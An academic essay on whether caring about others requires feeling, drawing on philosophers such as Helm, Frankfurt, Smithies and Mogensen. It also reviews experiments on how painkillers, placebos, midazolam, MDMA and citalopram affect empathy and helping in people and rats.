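### The case for including emotion

In *Freedom of the Heart*, the philosopher Helm describes an executive called Martin who works long hours and misses his son's school play and his daughter's soccer games. Martin can see that he and his children are losing something, but he feels no great loss and finds time at home a chore. He resolves to care more, but Helm argues that resolving isn't enough. To care about his daughter's soccer, Martin would have to look forward to her games, be disappointed when he can't go, hope for an upset, fear a late rally by the other side,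 and get angry at the referee.

On Helm's theory, to care about something is to have a consistent pattern of emotions and desires centred on it. The pattern is "projectible", meaning that it extends to situations that haven't come up. Someone who has seen how a father reacts when his child is fouled can guess how he would react if the child broke an ankle. The emotions are also rationally connected, so if a nurse who feared for a patient feels nothing on hearing that he is out of danger, her lack of relief needs explaining. She may be afraid of an infection, angry with a doctor and pleased with a blood test. These emotions have different objects, but they are connected because she cares about the patient.

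Helm allows that a person who cares about something may occasionally not feel the expected emotion. He also allows for mixed feelings, as in a spurned parent who cares about his child and wishes he didn't. But he thinks it makes no sense to say that a person cares about something if she would have no emotional response no matter what happened to it.

Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, argues that caring can't depend on reflection, because young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care even though they can't reflect much on their own motives. For example, a two-year-old can bring her crying mother a toy without having any opinion about her own desires. Jaworska also takes caring to involve many different emotions, and adopts Helm's explanation of what holds them together. On this approach, some other animals can care too. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of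 Love in Human Freedom?* (2014) distinguishes dogs and cats, which have the emotional capacities needed for caring, from computers and missiles, which don't. For example, a missile can follow a swerving aircraft but isn't disappointed when it misses.

These examples make the view attractive, but they don't isolate feeling. Martin lacks both warmth towards his family and any inclination to be with them. If he felt nothing at the games but never missed one, turned down a promotion that would have taken him abroad, and noticed his daughter's limp before the coach did, it would be much harder to say that he didn't care about her.

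Helm's explanation of how Martin could change raises a similar doubt. At first, Martin imitates the right emotions because he thinks a good father would have them. According to Helm, he succeeds when his daughter's situation moves him directly and he no longer needs the wish to be a good father. That seems a good way to tell whether a man is looking after his daughter or his self-image. But somebody who feels nothing could presumably act without that wish too. He could see her limping and go over to her without thinking about what fathers should be like.

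### Theories on which feeling is an extra

Harry Frankfurt, one of the most influential writers on caring, thought that it was a matter of the will. People have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't mind which of its desires it acts on a "wanton". On his account, to care about something is roughly to want your desire for it to be the one you act on, and to be satisfied with being like that. He thought that love, too, was a matter of the will, and that feelings usually accompany it but aren't what it consists in. The review of *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his description of love as "a configuration of the will", consisting in practical concern for what is good for the beloved.

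The nurse on the burns ward could meet Frankfurt's conditions after taking the drug. She wants the man's pain to stop, she is content for that desire to move her, and she turns down a second drug that would weaken the desire.

Helm thinks that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. The spurned parent cares without being satisfied with his caring, and a traditional housewife can come to care about a well-run home without ever having asked herself whether she wants to. Jaworska's young children make the same trouble for Frankfurt. Helm also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which many participants made themselves give what they took to be dangerous shocks, although it visibly disturbed them. They willed something that they cared about *not* doing. (Frankfurt could answer that they were hardly satisfied with their motives.)

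Helm's most relevant objection is that someone might want to help the victims of a distant famine, endorse that desire, have no conflicting desires, and still not care about the victims. This is convincing if the person likes the idea of being charitable but does nothing, and less convincing if she sells her car and sends the money. So Helm has shown that approving of one's own good intentions isn't enough for caring, but what is missing may be a desire strong enough to act on rather than a feeling.

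Jeffrey Seidman, another philosopher, argues instead that the emotions form a pattern because the reasons for them do. On his theory, to care about something is to be disposed to attend to it, and so to facts that bear on it, and to respond to the reasons those facts provide. If a patient's temperature climbs, that is a reason to fetch a doctor and to worry. If it falls again, that is a reason to be relieved.

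Seidman agrees with Helm that an unfeeling agent wouldn't care. He thinks a person who wants somebody to be well, and wants to go on wanting it, doesn't care about him if she isn't disposed to feel distress at his suffering or any of the other usual emotions. It isn't obvious why his theory requires this. He allows that people can pass over many reasons for emotion without being at fault. If the nurse attends closely to her patients and acts on every reason to act, but responds to none of the reasons to feel, she still seems to have both dispositions, although the second is narrower than usual. To deny that she cares, Seidman has to give special weight to reasons for feeling, and he needs a further argument for doing so.

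Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that feelings, like actions, are typical effects of wanting something for its own sake, not part of the wanting. In the same way, fever is a typical effect of flu, but a patient who takes paracetamol may have flu without fever. On their account, a person desires something when their brain treats it as a reward, so that getting it or missing it changes what they learn. Suppose a nurse who feels nothing tries two ways of lifting a dressing, and using the one that hurts the patient less becomes her habit. That would be some evidence that she still wants to spare him pain. If a drug stopped this kind of learning as well as her feelings, then on this theory it would take away the desire.

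Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that desire requires feeling, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he gets no pleasure from it. He isn't an automaton, since he would leave a radio alone if he thought it was wired to explosives. His state explains why he turns the radios on, but it gives him no reason to do so. Smithies holds that wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. He concludes that the man doesn't want the radios on, because he isn't disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of their being on. If so, a being that couldn't feel pleasure wouldn't want anything for its own sake, including an end to anyone's suffering.

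Quinn himself thought that the man lacks the belief that something good will come of turning radios on. Smithies replies that a groundless belief of this kind wouldn't help, and that a well-grounded one would only pass on the justification its grounds already supplied. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, finds this unconvincing, because one can require that the belief be well grounded, and Smithies gives no argument that only feelings could ground it. Philosophers have also proposed perception, intuition and testimony as grounds. Mogensen thinks that either a feeling or a judgement about value can make an action intelligible.

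He seems to be right, because the example gets much of its force from how hard it is to say what is good about a radio playing to nobody. Suppose instead that the man has an urge to relieve pain wherever he sees it. If he has no idea that pain is bad for people, he is as baffling as before. But if he relieves it because he knows how bad it is for them, his action makes sense, and it wouldn't make any more sense if he also felt pleasure beforehand.

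### Blocked feelings and unfelt emotions

Even if caring includes dispositions to emotion, the nurse needn't stop caring when she takes the drug. A wine glass packed in foam won't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the foam *masks* the glass's disposition to break, and the drug may mask the nurse's disposition to feel in the same way.

Mogensen uses this idea to answer an example of Dale Dorsey's. Stan, a city lawyer, judges that it would be good for him to move to a small town near his family and friends, but he is so burnt out that the prospect stirs nothing in him. Dorsey says that Stan still values small-town life, so valuing can't require feeling. Mogensen replies that Stan most naturally comes across as someone whose exhaustion is masking a fondness for small towns. He then imagines a Stan who is full of energy and loves the noise of the city. This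 Stan sincerely believes that a small town would be best for him, but whenever he visits one he turns glum and can hardly get out of bed. Mogensen thinks this Stan's belief is mistaken. The example is about what is good for Stan himself, but the point about masking also applies to caring about others.

If the nurse's drug wears off by Friday, it is presumably masking her emotional dispositions rather than removing them, and Helm can agree that she still cares on Thursday. A longer dose wouldn't obviously change this, since a glass set in concrete for a century is still fragile. Her dispositions survive if the drug blocks her feelings and leaves their source intact, but not if it destroys the source. A person who goes on caring under sedation therefore doesn't refute the view that caring includes emotional dispositions.

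But suppose that two nurses take a permanent dose of the drug and treat their patients in exactly the same way for thirty years, with the same attention and personal sacrifice. Without the drug, one would feel a great deal for the patients and the other would feel nothing. The defender has to say that one of them cares and the other doesn't, because of feelings that neither will ever have. A patient who learned this might reasonably wonder why the difference should matter to him.

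Another doubt is whether emotions have to be felt. A nurse's fear for a patient keeps attention on him, lowers the priority of other tasks, prompts a second check of the drip, and fades when the danger has passed. Perhaps an unfelt state could do all of this. Something like it may happen to a woman who realises only after her friend's operation that she has been snapping at people and rereading the same page all day. But she may have felt anxious without noticing, so it is hard to be sure about such cases.

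If an unfelt state can be fear, then premise 2 is false, because an agent without affect could still have the dispositions that caring requires. If fear has to be felt, the defender needs a reason why the feeling matters to caring, apart from its effects. Helm's argument doesn't clearly include one. He thinks of emotions as feelings, but he describes the pattern mostly in terms of what the responses are *to*, when they occur and how they fit together. Unfelt states could fit together in the same way.

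Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identify emotions with judgements, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty, since a being that never gets agitated would still lack emotions on their theories. If emotions are judgements, a calm being that judges a patient to be in danger might seem to fear for him. But as Mogensen points out, neither writer counts every judgement about value as an emotion. For Solomon, the judgement has to be hasty and dogmatic, and Nussbaum describes it as rushing towards its object.

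### Philanthropists, angels and Vulcans

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a philanthropist who can still help people in trouble but whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for them. The man tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps from duty alone, and Kant says his action then has genuine moral worth for the first time. He is a poor example here, though people often cite him as someone who does good without feeling, because grief may only be masking his sympathy, as burnout masks Stan's fondness for small towns.

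Kant adds a better example, a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's sufferings but helps from duty. Kant was asking what gives an action moral worth, not whether this man cares about anyone. Whether he does depends on what he takes his duty to be. Suppose he thinks he owes a tenth of his income to the poor, and after paying it he finds a hungry child on his doorstep. If he shuts the door because he has already paid, he was never concerned about the hungry. But Kant also wrote, in his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, that we have a duty to make other people's ends our own, so long as those ends aren't immoral. A cold man who did this would aim for the child to be fed. He may have adopted that aim out of duty, but he would keep trying to feed the child after his tenth had run out.

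The philosopher David DeGrazia imagines angels who are conscious, have no feelings, and aim to perform certain actions simply because they are right. He asks whether anything is at stake for the angels themselves, and thinks not, since it makes no emotional difference to them whether they succeed. The angels he describes may well lack concern for anyone, but that could be because their aim is to do right, rather than because they lack feeling. To separate the two, the example would need an angel who aims to stop a particular man's toothache because of what it is like for him. The three-step argument is about whether such an angel is possible.

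Vulcans come closer to this. Smithies warns that people tend to imagine them wrongly. A Vulcan can't be pleased about anything, so imagining one takes more than removing bodily pleasures and pains. An injured motorcyclist under a powerful anaesthetic can still be pleased to be alive. Spock isn't a Vulcan in this sense either, because he has some feelings and keeps them in check. So readers who find it easy to believe in a Vulcan doctor who cares about her patients may be picturing a calm human being.

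Without these feelings, the doctor can still do a good deal. Mogensen describes an agent, Artemis, who judges reasonably accurately what is good and bad and acts on those judgements, and he argues that nothing in this description requires her to feel anything. He considers the objection, usually traced to David Hume, that judgement never moves anyone without a desire. But "desire" can mean whatever state combines with a belief to produce intentional action, and Artemis may have desires in this sense without feeling anything. Most modern defenders of Hume's theory don't insist that a desire be a feeling.

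If Artemis worked on the burns ward, she could stay late to get a man a stronger painkiller because she judged that his pain was very bad for him. If someone asked why, she would mention his pain and nothing about herself. She would appear to have concern, as defined at the start.

A more serious worry is that Artemis, who has never had an unpleasant experience, may not grasp what is terrible about pain. She can learn from testimony that burns are terrible, and from people's behaviour that they would do almost anything to make the pain stop. But Persson and Savulescu (2017) claim in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* that people born unable to feel pain can't adequately imagine it in others, because imagination has to draw on one's own experiences. Still, people often act on second-hand knowledge. A man can want his wife to have a less painful labour, for her sake, without ever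 having been in labour himself.

Artemis clearly lacks grief. If the man dies, she has no more pain of his to prevent or relieve, and she would go on to the next bed, while the human nurse might grieve for him. Grief is part of what people have in mind when they say that someone cared about *him*, and Helm's theory explains why. So the claim that caring includes emotion is more plausible for love and friendship than for concern about suffering, which is mainly a matter of what a person will notice and do. Someone could reserve the word "caring" for the kind that includes emotion and say that Artemis is concerned without caring, but that would save the argument's conclusion only by changing its subject.

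Whether Vulcans have moral status is a separate question from whether they can care, since a newborn baby has moral status and isn't yet concerned about anyone. Smithies, unlike Chalmers, denies that Vulcans have moral status, because he thinks nothing can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing. Mogensen agrees that Vulcans have no welfare but thinks it would still be wrong to kill them, since they can govern their own lives.

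Smithies's claim that Vulcans have no desires of the relevant kind bears on both questions, since it would count against their welfare and their concern. But Mogensen's position shows that one can deny that Vulcans have welfare without denying that they have concern. If he is right, nothing is good or bad for Artemis, yet she can act because something is bad for her patient, which a psychological egoist would have trouble explaining.

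### If only the bad feeling goes

On the original drug, the nurse is still glad when someone's pain ends, so she isn't a Vulcan. On Helm's theory, she has lost about half of the pattern. She would even lose relief in the strict sense, which is what people feel when a fear ends, and would be glad of a patient's recovery much as people are glad of good weather. Helm requires only that emotions and desires be mostly consistent with each other, so he might say that she still cares, though less than fully.

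The answer is clearer on Smithies's theory. Wanting something requires a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of it, but not pain at the thought of missing it. If the nurse would be pleased to imagine the man asleep and comfortable, she can want that for its own sake. Her pleasure wouldn't make her selfish, just as the parents Smithies mentions aren't selfish for taking pleasure in their children's welfare.

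However, it matters what she is glad about. Suppose she finds a frayed cable in the ward kitchen. If she is glad only when pain stops, her feelings give her no reason to report it, since a fire would bring her more burns to soothe. A nurse who is glad at the thought of people being well does have a motive to report it. So gladness could take the place of distress, but only if it is about how people fare rather than about rescuing them.

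In an essay for Boston Review, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people are better off with compassion than with affective empathy. In his example, a close friend's child has drowned. An empathetic person would feel as much as possible of the friend's sorrow, whereas a compassionate one would feel love for the friend and want to help, without having to share the anguish. Citing the scholar Charles Goodman, Bloom borrows a distinction from Buddhist texts between "sentimental compassion", which exhausts the person who has it, and "great compassion", which is love without distress and can last indefinitely. He also cites experiments on training people in compassion, and describes a relative with cancer who got most from doctors who were calm when he was anxious.

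Persson and Savulescu disagree. They define compassion as feeling sad or unhappy because you believe someone else is suffering, so for them compassion always involves unpleasant feeling. But they distinguish it from concern, which they regard as a desire that things go well for others for their own sake. Someone powerful enough to keep everyone well would have concern but no occasion for compassion. What Bloom calls compassion includes the desire they call concern, so both sides agree that concern is not itself an unpleasant feeling.

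Although Bloom praises calm, he also says that it would be unnerving if someone he loved never flinched at his suffering, and that people who love him should worry about his misfortunes. Worry is unpleasant, but it isn't a copy of what the other person feels, since a patient may be in pain while his wife is afraid. So, at least among people who are close, Bloom has argued against *matching* feelings, not against unpleasant ones. The friend of the bereaved parent needn't feel a parent's grief, but most parents in that position would be hurt to learn that she felt fine.

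Persson and Savulescu's main disagreement with Bloom is about where concern comes from. They take empathy to be vividly imagining what another person feels, without actually feeling it. When a friend hits his thumb with a hammer, you can imagine his pain though your own thumb doesn't hurt. They think that without this kind of imagination people might not be concerned about anyone, even their own future selves. Bloom agrees that knowing someone is in pain isn't enough for concern, since con men and torturers know it too. Persson and Savulescu ask what else could turn that knowledge into concern, and complain that Bloom doesn't say. They add that concern has the same faults as empathy, being stronger for one person nearby than for thousands far away, which would make sense if concern came from empathy.

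This last argument is weaker than it looks. People also *notice* nearby suffering more, so limits on attention might explain both biases. Bloom reasonably points out that one can be concerned about millions of malaria victims, although it would be strange to claim empathy with them all. But he still needs to explain what makes a person care about a fact to which a torturer is indifferent.

Persson and Savulescu accept that people often help without empathising at the time. Someone who grabs a pedestrian before he steps in front of a bus has no time to imagine what he would suffer. They suggest that past empathy has left her with a standing motive to help. On this view, the drug wouldn't immediately end the nurse's concern. But they also think that people have to renew and widen their concern by deliberately imagining what others suffer, especially others they find easy to ignore. They think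 an imagined pain moves us because it resembles a real one, which we want to be rid of. If it moves us because it is unpleasant, the nurse on the drug can still imagine what a burn is like for a new patient, but this won't move her, and she will have only the concern she has already built up.

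## Does dulling the feeling reduce helping?

No existing drug works like the nurse's, which removes only the distress that other people's pain causes. But common painkillers and tranquillisers dull people's own pain or anxiety, and some may also dull what people feel for others. Researchers have given such drugs to students and rats, usually to test their effect on empathy and occasionally to test their effect on helping.

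### Painkillers and other people's pain

In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way published an experiment with paracetamol (acetaminophen). Some college students took 1,000 mg, the amount in two ordinary tablets, and others took a placebo, without knowing which they had taken. A commentary, *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*, reports that the students then heard short blasts of noise, some as loud as 105 decibels. They rated how unpleasant the noise was for them, how unpleasant it would be for another student, and how they felt about that student hearing it. The students on paracetamol rated the noise as less unpleasant both for themselves and for the other student, and reported less personal distress and less empathic concern.

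The nurse's drug leaves her knowing how much burns hurt, whereas paracetamol seems to have changed what the students believed about the other person. They presumably judged the noise by how it sounded to them, and it sounded less bad. Someone who thinks a noise is only a bit annoying has less reason to spare anybody from it, however much he cares.

Paracetamol also affects pleasant feelings. In *A Social Analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) found that the same dose reduced positive empathy, which is sharing other people's happiness. So paracetamol may be less like the nurse's original drug than like a weak version of the stronger one, which also removed her pleasant feelings.

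A placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, can have similar effects if people believe it is a strong painkiller. *A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) summarises several experiments in which a placebo lowered both people's own pain and their empathy for another person's. In one, the experimenters followed the placebo with naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's opioid receptors. Participants then reported more pain and more empathy for others' pain, which suggests that the two depend partly on the same chemistry. A placebo also has an advantage over paracetamol, because it can't make people drowsy by acting on the brain directly.

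Later results were less consistent. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), 45 people had a fake painkilling gel put on their right hand and looked at pictures of hands in painful situations. The gel reduced pain in their own right hand, but they felt no less for people with injured right hands than for people with injured left hands, and brain scans showed no difference either. This doesn't directly contradict the experiments with pills, because the experimenters compared one hand with the other and would have missed an equal drop in empathy for both.

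Another result from the same year is harder to explain away. *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, by Vecchio and De Pascalis, reports that a placebo lowered people's own pain and slightly lowered how unpleasant they found another person's pain, but did not lower their ratings of how much pain that person was in. If that small effect is real, it is closer to what the nurse's drug does, because the participants' feelings changed while their beliefs about the other person's pain stayed the same.

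Outside the laboratory, there is little sign that painkillers reduce helping. Banwinkler and colleagues surveyed 940 people, mostly young adults in Austria and Germany, and found no link between how often they took painkillers and their empathy or their attitudes to helping (the correlation with helping was −0.01). People who took painkillers more readily, for instance to treat a hangover, scored slightly lower on helping (−0.16) and on empathic concern (−0.12), but they may differ from others in many other ways. The survey might also have missed a short-lived effect, even a strong one. Its questions were about how people generally are, the average respondent took a painkiller about once a fortnight, and paracetamol leaves the body within a day or so.

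### Gripping hard to spare a stranger

Unlike these studies, *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) gave people the chance to make a sacrifice to help somebody. The 90 participants were students in Vienna. Half took a placebo, and the other half waited for the same length of time. Each student came in with a supposed second participant who was working for the experimenters.

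To make the placebo convincing, the researchers had a medical student pose as the study's doctor, hand over the pill and describe it as a powerful painkiller. Ten minutes later, the participants received electric shocks that they had earlier rated as moderately painful. The experimenters told them that they had rated these shocks as very or extremely painful, which made the pill seem to be working. The participants' belief in the pill rose from 65 to 79 on a scale from 0 to 100.

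Each participant then made 75 choices. If she rested, the other person would get six shocks. If she squeezed a handgrip hard enough, the other person would get one to five fewer. The required force varied from 30 to 70 per cent of her hardest squeeze, and she had to hold it for at least one second out of three. If she tried and failed, the other person would get ten shocks. The participants believed the other person found the shocks very painful, but nobody received any during this task.

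Overall, the placebo group didn't choose to help significantly less often. They helped less when squeezing would spare the other person only one shock, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When helping would spare two or more shocks, the groups didn't differ reliably, and for five shocks they were virtually identical. The way the group difference changed with the number of shocks accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in choices.

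When participants did choose to squeeze, those who had taken the placebo squeezed about 2 per cent less hard, averaging 0.43 on the researchers' measure of force against 0.44 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant in an analysis of individual trials, but a drop that small would seldom matter to the person getting the shocks. The researchers had also predicted that the placebo group would take longer to choose, but it didn't.

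The placebo group didn't report significantly less empathy than the control group, which counts against the obvious explanation that the pill reduced helping by reducing empathy. They felt less pain from their own shocks, as intended, but their ratings of the other person's pain, and of how unpleasant they found it, were close to the control group's. The differences in these ratings were between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 in a similar earlier study.

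Comparing individuals, Hartmann and colleagues found that people who felt less pain from their own shocks also found the other person's pain less unpleasant, and that people who found it less unpleasant chose to help less often. They conclude that unpleasant feeling "fully mediated" the placebo's effect on choices, meaning that the placebo changed people's choices by changing this feeling.

It's hard to put much weight on this result. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and it used how little pain people reported to judge how well the pill had worked, rather than comparing people who took the pill with those who didn't. Some people give low ratings to everything, so they would report little pain of their own and little distress at anyone else's with or without a pill. The researchers also measured people's own pain only after those people had made all their choices. The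 effect is also tiny. If the figures refer to the original scales, each point less of one's own pain (on a scale from 0 to 8) went with 0.37 points less unpleasantness, and each point less of unpleasantness went with 4 percentage points less helping. Together, that is about 1.5 percentage points less helping for each point less of one's own pain.

In their 2022 study, Hartmann's team replaced participants who didn't respond to the placebo, because they wanted to study people whose own pain had fallen. *To respond or not to respond* (Hartmann, Banwinkler and colleagues, 2023) later found that people who respond to placebo painkillers describe themselves as more helpful and as having fewer psychopathic traits than non-responders do. That comparison involved only 11 non-responders. But if the result holds, the 2022 placebo group was more helpful to begin with than the control group, and the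 study may have underestimated the drop in helping.

### Rats on a tranquilliser

Experimenters can dull a rat's emotions much more thoroughly. In the usual set-up, one rat is shut in a clear plastic tube in the middle of an arena while its cagemate roams free. The tube's door opens only from the outside. Over several days, many free rats learn to open it, and from then on they do so on most days.

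In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave some free rats midazolam, a sedative used to calm anxious patients, 15 minutes before each session. Others got nadolol, which blocks some of the bodily effects of stress (such as a racing heart) but doesn't enter the brain. A third group got an injection of salt water, and a fourth got no injection. Each rat had twelve daily sessions. If a rat hadn't opened the door after 40 minutes, the experimenters opened it halfway and recorded the time as 40 minutes. In a separate test with other rats, the tube held five chocolate chips instead of a cagemate.

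| Treatment | What was in the tube | Number of rats | Average minutes to open | Average openings in 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Cagemate | 16 | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| Salt water | Cagemate | 16 | 28.4 | 4.0 |
| Nadolol, 10 mg/kg | Cagemate | 16 | 28.1 | 4.3 |
| Midazolam, 1.25 mg/kg | Cagemate | 16 | 29.7 | 3.9 |
| Midazolam, 2 mg/kg | Cagemate | 16 | 37.7 | 1.0 |
| Salt water | Chocolate | 8 | 34.9 | 2.0 |
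| Midazolam, 1.25 mg/kg | Chocolate | 8 | 19.6 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, 2 mg/kg | Chocolate | 8 | 25.3 | 5.0 |

The rats on the higher dose of midazolam hardly ever freed their cagemates, but rats on the same dose opened the door for chocolate five times in twelve days, so they weren't too sleepy or confused to open it. It also seems that they could find out how to free a cagemate and then not bother to do it again. Rats without an injection opened the door again the next day after 78 of 81 openings, but rats on the higher dose did so after only 4 of 14.

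Rats on the lower dose of midazolam opened the door about as often as rats given salt water, though they were more likely to skip days after they had learned how. The evidence that midazolam reduces helping therefore comes mainly from one group of 16 rats.

The chocolate test isn't a perfect control either. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues acknowledge that midazolam can make food more appealing, and the rats injected with salt water opened the door for chocolate only twice on average. The injection may have made rats nervous about entering the middle of the arena, and midazolam may have calmed them. But that should also have made it easier for them to approach a trapped cagemate, and their approaches to the door were less useful. The drug seems to have removed something that specifically drew rats to free another rat.

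That something probably wasn't the bodily side of stress, because nadolol had no effect. A study of people also gives little reason to think that calming the body makes people care less about others. In Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2013), *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement*, volunteers took propranolol, a drug related to nadolol, which slowed their hearts without changing their mood. They became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. But the dilemmas were imaginary, so the study didn't test whether the drug changed how much people help.

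Ben-Ami Bartal's team taped the door shut for one session and measured corticosterone, a stress hormone, in 20 rats that had watched a trapped cagemate for 40 minutes. Over the next twelve days, the rats whose hormone levels had risen most were the slowest to open the door, and differences in the hormone accounted for about half of the variation in speed. This fits Batson's view that personal distress tends to make people want to get away. The researchers suggest that helping peaks at moderate arousal, with too little making a rat indifferent and too much making it afraid. That is plausible, but the evidence on low arousal comes from midazolam, which acts on the brain in several ways, and the evidence on high arousal comes from corticosterone, which rises with pleasant excitement as well as with fear.

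### Do the rats just want company?

Some researchers think a rat opens the door because it wants another rat to play with. If so, midazolam may have reduced the first rat's interest in company, and the experiment provides no evidence about concern.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues cite two findings from other experiments against the objection that the rats only wanted company. Rats kept freeing cagemates even when a barrier separated them afterwards. And in an experiment by Nobuya Sato and colleagues, rats opened a door to let a soaked rat out of a pool, but didn't open it when the pool was dry. Rats that only wanted company should have opened it in both cases.

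In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found that white rats freed strangers of their own strain about as readily as cagemates (10 of 12 learned to free strangers, and 6 of 8 learned to free cagemates). Only 4 of 16 learned to free strangers of an unfamiliar, black-and-white strain. After living with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, 8 of 12 freed black-and-white strangers. Among white rats raised from birth with black-and-white ones, 5 of 8 freed black-and-white strangers and 1 of 8 freed white strangers. These results suggest that rats learn whom to help. But an animal looking for company might also prefer the kind it grew up with, so the results don't show whether the rats were trying to help or seeking company.

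Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, for this reason write of "door opening" rather than "helping". They first trained 14 rats to open the door for food. These rats then opened it sooner for a trapped cagemate than for nothing, but not as soon as they had for food when hungry. So rats get something out of opening the door to a trapped cagemate, though it remains unclear what.

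Even if the rats aren't seeking company, the midazolam experiment raises the same question about them that the escape experiments raised about people. A rat might open the door only to end its own upset, or it might want its cagemate free and need the upset to make it act. Midazolam would stop it in either case, so the experiment shows that some feeling or arousal affects what rats do, but not whether they were ever concerned for the other rat.

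### Ecstasy and the soaked rat

MDMA (ecstasy) is a useful comparison because it usually makes people and rats more sociable. Sáez-Briones, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour*, expected it to increase helping. They put one rat in 5 cm of water and another in a dry chamber next to it, with a door between them that the dry rat could open. They ran 67 pairs through daily five-minute sessions for twelve days, then swapped the roles.

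MDMA at 5 and 10 mg/kg stopped the dry rats from opening the door at all. Doses of 1 mg/kg or less made no clear difference at first. After the swap, when the dry rats had themselves been in the water, 0.5 and 1 mg/kg also reduced door opening, and only the lowest dose (0.25 mg/kg) had no effect.

MDMA makes rats more sociable, so if rats open doors for company, it might have made them open more. But Sáez-Briones and colleagues suspect that the drug interfered with learning or remembering how to open the door, and left the rats' willingness to help intact. Their main reason is that, in anaesthetised rats, MDMA strengthened changes in brain connections that other researchers have linked to sociable behaviour. This evidence is indirect, because anaesthetised rats can't show whether they would help. Sáez-Briones and colleagues also point out that MDMA can reduce anxiety at 10 mg/kg, in which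 case it may work much as midazolam does. The midazolam researchers ran a simpler check by putting food behind the door, but the MDMA study didn't include one. Without it, we can't tell whether the rats had stopped caring, stopped being upset or forgotten how to open the door.

### A drug that made people harm others less

An antidepressant had the opposite effect. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 30 mg of citalopram, which increases the action of the brain chemical serotonin. The volunteers made 172 choices between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of mildly painful electric shocks. The shocks were for the volunteer in some choices and for an anonymous stranger in others. The experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end.

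Crockett and colleagues described each person's choices with a number κ (kappa), which measures how much weight the person gives to shocks compared with money. Leaving out a correction for the fact that people mind losses more than they like gains, the value of an option that brings Δ*m* more money and Δ*s* more shocks is

(1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*.

Volunteers on the placebo wanted an average of 44p to give a stranger one more shock, and those on citalopram wanted 73p. For shocks to themselves, the averages were 35p and 60p. Over the whole experiment, the volunteers on citalopram gave strangers 35 fewer shocks and themselves 30 fewer. A person with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. The price at which a person is indifferent to one more shock is κ/(1 − κ) pounds, so the average prices for shocking a stranger correspond to a κ of about 0.31 on the placebo and 0.42 on citalopram.

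Citalopram didn't change how much pain the volunteers could feel or reliably change their mood, although there were hints that it made them feel more troubled. So a drug can change how much people will pay to spare a stranger pain without greatly changing how they say they feel. But the volunteers were asked about general feelings, such as being troubled or feeble, and not about sympathy for the stranger, so their sympathy might have changed unnoticed.

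Citalopram also made the volunteers more protective of themselves to about the same extent, so it probably didn't increase their concern for others in particular. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (2013) describes a theory that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. Being slower to act can't fully explain the citalopram result, because Crockett's team had people act to reduce shocks in some choices and to increase them in others, and impulsiveness didn't explain the effect. But the result is consistent with a general dislike of pain, whoever feels it. The effect of a single dose in healthy people is also weak evidence about patients, who take citalopram for months.

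In a second experiment with 86 volunteers, the same team tested levodopa, which raises dopamine levels. People on the placebo wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Levodopa largely removed this difference and led people to give strangers about ten more shocks. Again, the volunteers' reported feelings didn't change significantly.

### What a drop in helping can mean

Suppose the nurse's drug is real, and she helps less after taking it. This could have causes other than the most obvious one, that she cares less.

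She may have missed a cue that her pang used to give her. If so, a monitor would solve the problem. In the Vienna experiment, participants saw on a screen how many shocks they could prevent, so they didn't need to notice a cue. The free rat had to notice its trapped cagemate's distress for itself, and midazolam might have made the cagemate's calls or smell less noticeable.

The pill may leave a participant with less energy, which would be hard to tell from weaker concern in the Vienna study. Suppose that preventing each shock is worth 1 to her, and that squeezing the handgrip takes enough effort that she does it only when the shocks she would prevent are worth more than 0.9 in total. She will squeeze to prevent even one shock. If the pill lowers the value of preventing a shock to 0.8, she won't squeeze to prevent one but will still squeeze to prevent two, which is worth 1.6. So a slight weakening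 of concern would reduce helping mainly where it does the least good, which is where it dropped in Vienna. But the same thing would happen if her concern stayed the same and squeezing felt harder, raising the threshold to 1.1.

Hartmann and colleagues tried to separate these by asking participants to squeeze for a cash bonus of their own. The placebo group squeezed as hard as the control group, which counts against a general loss of energy. But there was only one such trial, and people who are slightly listless can probably still manage one good squeeze for money. (The researchers offer a different explanation of the pattern. They suggest that people feel obliged to help when they can prevent a lot of pain, whatever they feel, so that a change in feeling makes a difference only when the stakes are low.)

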